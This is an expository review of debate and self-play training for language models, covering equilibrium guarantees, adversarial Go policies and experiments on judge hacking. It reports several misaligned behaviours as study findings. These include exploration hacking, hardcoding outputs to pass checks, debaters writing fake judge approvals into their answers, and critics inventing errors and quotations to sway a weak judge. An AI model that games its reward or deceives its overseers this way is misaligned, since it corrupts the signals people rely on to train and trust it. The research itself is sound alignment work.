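In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each round, apart from occasional errors. In the long run, k feedback errors add roughly k mistakes, and the learner's error rate approaches that of the feedback. In debate, feedback errors can multiply the number of mistakes. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16dk mistakes in expectation, so the damage can't be much worse than the example suggests.

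These limits let an adversary choose when the errors occur, but random errors can also do harm. In another of their examples, the judge gives the right verdict after three out of four possible exchanges, and the debaters can learn the truth by taking the majority of many verdicts. If the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, only two thirds of three quarters of the verdicts, or half, are right. The verdicts then carry no information, and the debaters can only guess.

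### Close to equilibrium

Even with a reliable judge, training may only come close to optimal play. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near equilibrium would still try to be honest, even if they sometimes missed arguments, but admitted that this was "far from a solid argument".

Suppose a true answer wins 51% of the time and a false one wins 50%, whatever the opponent does. Honesty is the only minimax strategy, but a debater that always lies falls short of the game's value by only one percentage point. Low exploitability therefore implies honesty only if lying greatly reduces the debater's chance of winning.

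Irving and colleagues also worried that training could cycle. Both debaters might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and one of them could start winning by lying. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but it isn't guaranteed to.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. The model must have reached an approximate equilibrium of the whole game, and there must be a limit on how often it gives wrong answers in any such equilibrium. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. One obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it.

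To check whether Alice is holding back, Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing her and continuing to train Bob. If her reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she wasn't. The test in effect estimates her exploitability, but it can miss weaknesses that Bob is unable to find.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate, in which Alice breaks a claim into parts and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Both debaters started as copies of Llama 3.2, a small open model with 1 billion parameters, and debated reading-comprehension questions about passages several thousand words long. Stronger commercial models judged in place of a human. Bob trained in every iteration to match his probabilities to the judge's rulings, while Alice trained in every fifth iteration to increase her reward, which depended on exposing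 Bob's errors and reaching correct answers.

Neither Alice nor Bob improved much. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. Bob's errors still fluctuated, and Alice's reward was close to zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, Alice's sub-claims were mostly unrelated to one another, and Bob's estimates stayed near 0.5 even though he could read the passage.

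Guan and Hou found that Alice remained almost identical to the original model, although their abstract describes agents that converge to degenerate strategies and exploit the estimator's weaknesses. The smallest version trained for up to 100 iterations, so Alice received at most 20 updates. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, but with so little training they can't rule out the simpler explanation that the models were too weak and had too little practice.

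The experiment also differs from the game in the theorem. Guan and Hou trained Bob to be accurate, whereas in the theorem his score is the exact opposite of Alice's. They kept the debates shallow and didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem that prover-estimator debate is meant to solve.

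## What does equilibrium guarantee in language-model self-play?

Guan and Hou's debaters barely improved, but self-play has measurably improved language models in other games. These games have different win conditions, and an exact equilibrium would guarantee something different in each.

| What awards the win | What an exact equilibrium would ensure | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, as in tic-tac-toe or poker | At least the value of the game against any opponent | Whether the model can reason about anything else |
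| A reward model that rates replies for safety | An average rating no worse than a refusal would get, on every prompt | Whether the ratings are right |
| People's preferences between two answers | People prefer the model's answers to any rival's at least half the time | Whether the preferred answers are true |
| A computer that runs the code in question | The right output on every task in the game | Anything that running code can't settle |

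### Fixed rules

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card game in which optimal play includes bluffing) and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, with an instruction specifying its current role, and writes out its reasoning before each move. The only reward comes at the end of the game and is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely.

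Some roles make winning easier, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL therefore subtracts a running average for that game and role from each reward. If the first player averages 0.4, for instance, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models almost stopped writing out their reasoning, and their average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With it, the score rose from 40% to 47%.

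Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the trained models on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. For comparison, they trained models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | Before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
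| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4%, most of the way to its final score. The gains were large for the three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and only one or two points for the other two. Liu, Yu and colleagues think habits of reasoning carry over from the games. By their count, the models worked through cases one by one in 72% of games late in training and in 71% of mathematics solutions, but the models calculated expected values in 78% of games and only 28% of solutions.

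No minimax theorem predicts that self-play will improve a model's reasoning. A printed list of the best move in every tic-tac-toe position is a minimax strategy, but it's no use for arithmetic. Liu, Yu and colleagues discovered this side effect by experiment, and it didn't require near-perfect play. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on all three games won 54% of its games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at tic-tac-toe, 54% at Kuhn poker and 33% at negotiation.

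Language models also don't find equilibria reliably when asked for them directly. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave a 9-billion-parameter model random payoff tables and asked for both players' equilibrium strategies. They counted a success if, in the best of four attempts, the two strategies' combined exploitability was less than 10% of the payoff range. The model succeeded on 34% of two-by-two tables and 2% of five-by-five tables. Having each player always choose the single row or column with the best worst case would have succeeded on 72% and 28%. After training on solved two-by-two and three-by-three tables, the model succeeded on 61% of the five-by-five tables, a size not included in that training.

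### A reward model as referee

In *SPIRAL*, nobody disputes who won, but a game about safe behaviour needs a judge to decide what counts as safe. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a system in which one language model plays both an attacker that writes a prompt and a defender that replies. A reward model rates the exchange.

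They prove a theorem about an idealised version of this game. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and the attacker gets the negative of that score. Refusing to answer always scores 0, because a refusal is safe but unhelpful. Theorem 1 states that in any Nash equilibrium the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. The proof is by contradiction:

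1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt, scoring −1.
2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium score is −1.
3. A defender that refused every prompt would score at least 0 against the same attacker. The defender could therefore gain by switching, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

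"Safe" here means only that the reward model doesn't rate the reply as unsafe. The proof doesn't depend on whether replies are actually harmful, so if the reward model fails to flag dangerous instructions written in verse, for example, a defender at equilibrium can still supply them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues describe the replies as safe "as judged by a reward model", and say that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training reaches one.

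The theorem also allows the model to be useless. Refusing every prompt guarantees a score of 0, so it is a minimax strategy whenever the attacker has a prompt to which no reply can score more than 0.

The proof assumes that the defender has one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. The paper doesn't cover that case, in which an equilibrium can include unsafe replies. Suppose the value of the game is 0 because there is a prompt, P, to which the best reply is a refusal, which scores 0. To another prompt, Q, a helpful reply would score 1 and a dangerous one −1. The attacker always sends P. The defender refuses P but would answer Q helpfully half the time and dangerously the other half. The defender's average score on Q would be ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to Q. The defender gains nothing by improving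 its answers to Q, because Q never comes up. The two strategies are therefore in equilibrium, although half the defender's replies to Q would be unsafe.

If the game's value is 0, at most half of the replies to the prompt Q can be unsafe at equilibrium. When a share u of them is unsafe, the defender's average score on Q is at most (1 − u) − u = 1 − 2u. This is negative if u is above ½, and the attacker would then switch to Q. For a game with value v, the limit is (1 − v)/2. Prompts that the equilibrium attacker does send can't get unsafe replies, since the defender would score more by refusing them.

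The reward that Liu, Jiang and colleagues used in training narrows this gap. The defender scores for giving harmless replies, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. If every prompt has a reply that earns the maximum score, a defender can guarantee that score by always giving such a reply. Every minimax defender must then earn the maximum on every prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. A classifier still assigns the scores. Training also added rewards for the right format and for attacks that stayed faithful to their assigned topic. These aren't zero-sum, so the theorem applies only approximately to the game used in training.

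The experiments are separate evidence, because nobody showed that the trained models had reached an equilibrium. Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen2.5-14B, gave harmful replies to 74.2% of the disguised harmful requests in a benchmark called WildJailbreak before self-play and 37.2% after. A version trained only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks, gave harmful replies to 50.5%, so training against an opponent that adapted helped. The self-play model also kept answering nearly all harmless requests.

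Some tests used judges that were not involved in training, so the models are unlikely to have merely learned to score well with the training judge. One such test was X-Teaming, an automated attack that spreads a harmful request over several conversation turns. It succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model in 76% of cases before training and 66% after.

Yet in training, the defender's replies to its own attacker were almost always harmless. We would expect this pattern if the defender were secure against the attacks it faced in training but weak against others, although the benchmarks alone can't show that this was the cause.

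### People's preferences

In a preference game, the winner is whichever of two answers people like better. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed training language models on such a game. The usual method trains a reward model that gives each answer a single score, which can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Munos and colleagues instead train a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other.

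In the game, two players answer the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The payoffs add up to 1 and both players have the same options, so the game's value is ½. People therefore prefer an equilibrium strategy's answers at least half the time, on average, whatever the rival does.

Munos and colleagues illustrate this with a population divided over three answers, here called A, B and C. Suppose 30% of people prefer B to A, 35% prefer A to C, and 35% prefer C to B. Each group is indifferent between the answers in the other two pairs and chooses by tossing a coin. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer on the left.

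| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 35% | 67.5% |
| B | 65% | 50% | 32.5% |
| C | 32.5% | 67.5% | 50% |

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. Each answer loses to another, so the equilibrium strategy has to randomise. It answers A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. Against this mix, A wins 0.35 × 50% + 0.35 × 35% + 0.30 × 67.5% = 50% of the time, as do B and C. A reward model would score A slightly above the others. A language model trained to maximise that score would always answer A, which loses to B 65% of the time.

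Munos and colleagues argue that the mix reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a single answer would. That seems right for questions of taste. But if the question is factual and only A is true, the equilibrium strategy gives a false answer 65% of the time.

At equilibrium, a model can also give a false answer every time, if a majority prefers that answer to each of the others. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when such a preferred answer exists and no two answers tie, the only equilibrium is always to give it. A rival that sometimes gives another answer wins less than half the time against a model that always gives the preferred one.

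In one of their examples, the fourth of four answers beats the first, second and third with 53%, 52% and 51% of the votes. Suppose the fourth answer is a popular misconception and the third is true. A strategy that always gives the misconception has an exploitability of zero. A strategy that always gives the true answer wins at least 49% of the time against any rival, so its exploitability is only one percentage point, but the equilibrium strategy still never gives the true answer.

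*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) covers cases where no single answer beats all the others. In these cases, there is still a smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside the group. Under a stated condition on how preferences become payoffs, an equilibrium strategy uses only answers from this group, so it never gives the true answer if that answer is outside the group.

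Liu, Long and colleagues also show that, in a model where people rank answers largely at random, the probability that any answer beats all the others shrinks to zero as the number of answers grows. With many answers, the equilibrium therefore almost always mixes at least three of them. Factual questions may not fit this model well, since people who know the answer don't rank at random.

Developers often replace people with an AI judge, and the equilibrium then follows the judge's preferences. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented one such method, Direct Nash Optimization. Three rounds of training raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, from 31.7% to 45.3%. GPT-4o also judged the contest, rated the answers used in training and wrote model answers for Llama to learn from. Tsai and colleagues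 warn that judges tend to favour models trained on the judges' own output. They also cite evidence that a strategy can do very well with an AI judge while ignoring the question. On the same benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that a program that gave one specially crafted response to every prompt won 86.5% of the time.

Training usually adds a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Munos and colleagues prove that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as a quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of imperfectly rational players. The penalty also weakens the guarantee, because a rival that has moved further from the original model incurs a larger penalty. Such a rival can therefore win more than half of its contests against the equilibrium model, and the equilibrium still holds.

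### Running the code

Correctness can also decide a self-play game. Absolute Zero, a 2025 system by Zhao and colleagues, trains one model both to write short coding tasks and to solve them. The system checks the answers by running code.

Suppose each task consists of a program and an input, and the solver has to predict the output. The solver scores 1 for the correct output and 0 otherwise, and the proposer receives the negative of that score. If the program prints 7, an answer of 8 scores 0 however well it is written or argued. A solver that always predicts the correct output secures 1, the highest possible score, so every minimax solver must be right on every task, including tasks that the proposer never sets. The minimax guarantee is a guarantee of correctness here because the program's actual output defines the correct answer, much as the rules of Go define who has won.

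The guarantee assumes that the solver can find the output, and that the program stops and gives the same output every time. It is weaker for other kinds of coding task. If the solver has to write a program that matches a description, and the computer checks it on only five inputs, the solver can get full marks by writing a program that just stores the outputs for those five inputs, which is reward hacking.

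A zero-sum game between a task proposer and a solver wouldn't make good training, since the proposer could win by setting tasks too hard for any solver. Absolute Zero instead rewards its proposer for tasks that the solver gets right only some of the time. That game isn't zero-sum, so the minimax theorem doesn't apply, but the solver's score still depends on whether its answers are correct.

### Does training reach an equilibrium?

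Suppose a model learns rock-paper-scissors by repeatedly switching to the best reply to its previous version. If the first version always plays rock, the next always plays paper, the one after that always plays scissors, and then the cycle repeats. Each version beats its predecessor every time, but all are equally exploitable because each loses every round to some opponent.

The average of the versions does much better. A player who picks one of the first three versions at random before each round plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, which is the equilibrium. With 100 versions, the proportions are 34%, 33% and 33%, and the player loses at most 0.01 per round on average.

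This procedure works only because the three moves are evenly matched. In the preference game above, it also cycles from A to B to C and back, so its average gives each answer a third of the time. But the equilibrium proportions are 35%, 35% and 30%, and people would prefer answer A to the average mix 50.8% of the time. Fictitious play, a better procedure, replies to the mix of all earlier versions instead of only the latest one. Its average converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and so do the average strategies of two players who use a learning algorithm like the one in Roth's proof.

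To benefit from such a result, a developer would have to keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each conversation. Developers normally release a single version, often the last, and Munos and colleagues note that the latest strategy may keep circling the equilibrium without approaching it. Tsai and colleagues point out that the guarantee for Direct Nash Optimization applies to the mixture of all versions under ideal conditions. The practical method selects one version, learns from limited data and uses approximate ratings, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

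Some algorithms do bring the final version to an equilibrium. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this takes conservative updates. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the model against a blend of its current and original versions. After T steps, the model's distance from the equilibrium of the game with the penalty is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the weight of the penalty. When τ is 0.1, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. The proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of every possible answer separately, which is impossible for a neural network that writes long texts.

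In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) identify a further obstacle. They show that the standard iterative method can become exponentially less efficient as the penalty gets weaker, because it explores too few different answers. They propose a version that avoids this.

A small design choice can stop a model from learning anything through self-play. Nie and colleagues analyse a set-up in which the same output counts as both players' move, so an output that earns r in one role earns −r in the other. When training pools the two rewards, they cancel out, and the model receives no signal about strategy. SPIRAL avoids this because each move belongs to only one role.

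A model's results against its earlier versions can't show how close it is to equilibrium. In *SPIRAL*, the model won between 50% and 53% of games against its version from 16 steps before, measured at three points across the training run. Liu, Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the opponent remained challenging as the model improved. But two perfect players would also split their games evenly, and so would two players with the same serious weakness. To find such a weakness, researchers have to train an opponent to exploit it.

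### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Go is a useful test case because its programs have had far more self-play than any language model in these experiments and play far better than people. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo and let the adversary query KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

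Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, or looking ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary enclosed one small corner and scattered stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that those stones were lost and remove them before counting. KataGo, seemingly far ahead, passed, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game.

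The Tromp–Taylor rules, a precise set of rules for computer Go, don't remove such stones. The leftover stones cancelled KataGo's points for the area around them, so the adversary won with the points from its corner. KataGo had trained under these rules and was set to use them, so it made a real mistake in the game it was playing. Under the usual human way of scoring, KataGo would have won with the same final board. A minimax guarantee would cover only the scoring rule that the program had trained on.

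Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary. This one won by the ordinary standards of Go. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a danger KataGo did not detect. It won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play much better than the best humans. Even with 10 million positions per move, the unpatched KataGo lost 72% of the time.

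The adversary was a poor player that lost to amateurs, and human experts learned to beat KataGo with the same trick. Perfect play would win half the games on average if the players swapped colours. A program that loses 95.7% of its games to some opponent therefore has an exploitability of at least 45.7 percentage points, however well it plays against everyone else.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

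KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original adversary. But a new version of the ring attack won 56% of games against a May 2024 network, the most recent that Tseng and colleagues attacked, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against a December 2023 network that used less search.

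The next defence was a nine-round arms race in which Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it 81% of the time at 512 positions per move. This new adversary's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 positions, so the defence had some effect. The last adversary from the arms race still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions.

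Finally, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame. The new program played at a professional level or better but lost 78% of its games against a ring attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is part of the problem, because both sides have the same blind spots, so training gives neither an incentive to explore the positions that both would misplay.

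They found that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources, and suggest that defending against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually make a program secure. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, or using methods designed to approach an equilibrium, such as the one behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego.

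## What do models learn when they are paid to convince a judge?

Answers to most questions people ask language models can't be scored by fixed rules, as a game of Go can, so developers often have another model judge them. Training then rewards whatever convinces that judge. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured what models learn under this kind of reward, some with an opponent that could object and some without.

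### A debate about competition mathematics

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model to debate mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the training reward.) One copy of the model, Alice, writes a solution, and a second copy, Bob, writes a critique of it. A judge then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is her share of the votes. If she gets six, she scores 0.75 and Bob scores 0.25. As in Self-RedTeam, one model learns both roles, while the judge never changes.

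The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is smaller than the debaters, which are a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. It can solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The debaters started slightly below that level and soon passed it, unlike Guan and Hou's debaters, which barely improved. Kenton and colleagues chose this pairing to imitate a future in which older models supervise the training of stronger ones.

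Every problem had a known answer, which Kenton and colleagues used to measure how often Alice was right but not to train her in the debates. For comparison, they also trained Alice without Bob, and trained her with an answer checker in place of the judge.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, with the weaker model as judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, with the same judge | 74.7% |
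| Alice alone, scored against the true answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or 45%, of the gap between training with a fallible judge and training on the true answers. This estimate is rough because Kenton and colleagues trained on the true answers only once. If the real ceiling were 75.9%, the lower confidence limit they give for it, debate would have recovered nearly two thirds of the gap. They also give a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the single player's, but say this is overconfident because repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent.

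The gain of two points is small and matters less than what happened after accuracy peaked. Alice's accuracy fell without Bob, even as her reward kept rising, but levelled off near its best when Bob was there. A developer who has no true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so can't stop training then.

### How the verdicts lost their meaning

Kenton and colleagues track reward hacking through the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 if every verdict is correct and around 0 if the verdicts carry no information. The formula is

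(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge rejects.

The judge's accuracy would be a poor substitute. Suppose, for example, that Alice gets 75 of 100 problems right both early and late in training.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's reward | Judge's accuracy | Coefficient |
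|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 80% | 85% | 0.58 |
| Late | 74 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 97% | 76% | 0.17 |

Alice's reward rises by 17 points although she solves no more problems. The late judge is still right 76% of the time, but a judge who accepted everything would be right 75%.

In the real experiment, the coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained alone and held up much longer when she trained with Bob. When she trained alone, she learned to write the judge's verdict into her own solution. About 90% of her solutions contained remarks imitating the judge or Bob by 30% of the way through training, and later nearly all of them did. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

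One of these problems concerns a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might be left, and that letter 9 would then arrive and go first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. She added that Bob could find no flaws and that the judge would find her logic clean. The judge accepted her answer, but it was wrong. The secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 may arrive after some of the others are finished. Each set of k letters left from the first seven therefore allows k + 2 orders, and adding these up over all such sets gives 704.

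With Bob present, mistakes like this could lose Alice votes. On a problem that asked for the smallest value of an expression, Alice found a lower limit for one part and assumed that the part could reach it. Bob pointed out in under 100 words that no positive numbers make it do so, and the judge worked through the algebra and ruled against her. On another problem, where Alice was right, Bob made up an objection about a special case, which the judge checked and rejected.

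Part of the judge's better record may be due to slower training rather than the critic. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, by three quarters. Only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning would delay reward hacking even without a critic, though it explains the higher peak less easily. Training Alice alone at the lower rate would help separate the two explanations.

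The plateau doesn't show that Alice and Bob had reached an equilibrium either. Kenton and colleagues matched each against slightly earlier and later versions of the other, and found little consistent progress after about 40% of training and no clear cycling. But as in *SPIRAL*, results against neighbouring versions can't show how exploitable the model is.

### Payoffs against instructions

Bob's default instructions described him as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. But his reward was always 1 minus Alice's, so confirming a correct solution lost him votes. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when he would criticise ambiguities in the wording of the problem if he had no stronger objection. Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing Bob simply to make the strongest case against Alice, and he ended up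 behaving the same way.

The reward also overrode an instruction to mislead. Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give a wrong final answer and hide the mistake. At first she complied, sometimes clumsily. One solution contained the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, she began solving the problems instead, and her peak accuracy came close to normal. They suspect that a correct solution was the easier way to win.

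Bob's case was less encouraging. With a weakened judge and an instruction to bring about the wrong verdict, he invented arithmetic errors in Alice's work, and training didn't stop him. When Alice was right, a wrong verdict both followed his instruction and earned him reward, and the judge believed the invented errors. The outcomes resemble the small game with behaviour b, in which both players do whatever the payment rule rewards. Still, an instruction is a mild kind of misalignment, and a model that had learned to deceive habitually in earlier training might be harder to correct.

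### A critic who wins too often

Kenton and colleagues limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, their length swayed the judge, and Bob won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models results in a hacked judge by default, unless developers restrict the players.

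A critic who exaggerates doesn't always do this much damage, because Alice learns from differences in reward. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, which gives right answers a 30-point advantage. If Bob's rhetoric lowers both rates by 50 points, to 40% and 10%, the advantage is unchanged. If Bob wins every debate, both rates fall to 0 and the advantage disappears.

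The weakened judge had no hidden reasoning and fewer than fifty words for its assessment, so it could hardly solve the problems by itself. Against this judge, Bob relied mainly on bluffs. He made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. When Alice was allowed a rebuttal, her accuracy rose almost to its level with the standard judge and no rebuttal, but she also began to use capitals and accusations in her rebuttals. With the standard judge, a rebuttal did not help in preliminary tests.

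Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this by design. They say outright that Bob may lie, and compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues his side whatever the facts. They can allow this because a developer would keep only Alice's first answer after training. Their aim is narrower than Irving and colleagues' hope that both debaters would be honest, and closer to what a validating judge can ensure.

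The word limit can stop Bob from explaining a subtle error properly, and the judge may then miss it. Another experiment suggests that explaining errors to this judge is hard in any case. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when training rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when it rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues don't know whether the judge was too hard to sway or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

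### A similar experiment with more judge hacking

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment from about the same time. The Proposer's accuracy rose during training, and with a weak judge it rose more with a critic than without one. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. When it had two turns, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the final statement, when the Proposer could no longer reply. After the first 50 training steps, the weak judge's verdicts matched the truth much less often, mostly because the judge was rejecting correct solutions.

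Accuracy could rise anyway because of how training used the rewards. The method takes eight attempts at each problem and scores each one relative to the average reward of the eight. If a correct solution convinces the judge 20% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, correct solutions still score higher on average, even though most of them fail to convince the judge.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
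|---|---|---|
| Debaters | A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Problems | Similar to a selective US school contest, the AIME | The two hardest levels of an older benchmark, MATH |
| Length of a critique | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Last word | Bob, or Alice if she has a rebuttal | The critic |

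Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems before training, which they think led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by restricting how long it could reason. That may be why the two groups' accuracy results are hard to compare, but it explains the critic's behaviour less convincingly. The speaking order can't fully explain that behaviour either, because Bob also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' basic design. The word limit and the judge's strength seem more likely explanations. When Kenton and colleagues removed the limit or weakened the judge, Bob behaved much like the Qwen critic, so the two sets of results are closer than their headlines suggest.

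Wells and colleagues trained each version only once and put more work into the debate prompts than the single-player prompts, so they treat the accuracy gain only as preliminary evidence. They suggest penalising the critic when the Proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training at all. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions and keeping those that did best with the judge. Without a critic, this raised the Proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic round removed the effect, but optimising the critic as well made no statistically significant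 difference. They used only ten coding problems, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

### When a critic helps the judge

Debate training can work only if the critic makes the verdicts more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured the critic's effect without any training, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A Proposer solves a problem and argues for its answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. In the comparison condition, the judge hears only the Proposer.

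The gains in the table are in percentage points of a score that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the arguments itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
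| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which one matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account of the same research with an added mathematics test, describes the requirement as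 a minimum level of capability in the judge.

In the successful pairs, the critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected right ones. That is useful for training, where accepting a wrong answer means rewarding it. Later rounds of argument made almost no difference. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge did benefit from a rebuttal, but it faced a Bob trained to bluff, so rebuttals may become useful only once critics have learned to mislead.

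### Selecting debaters for persuasion or for truth

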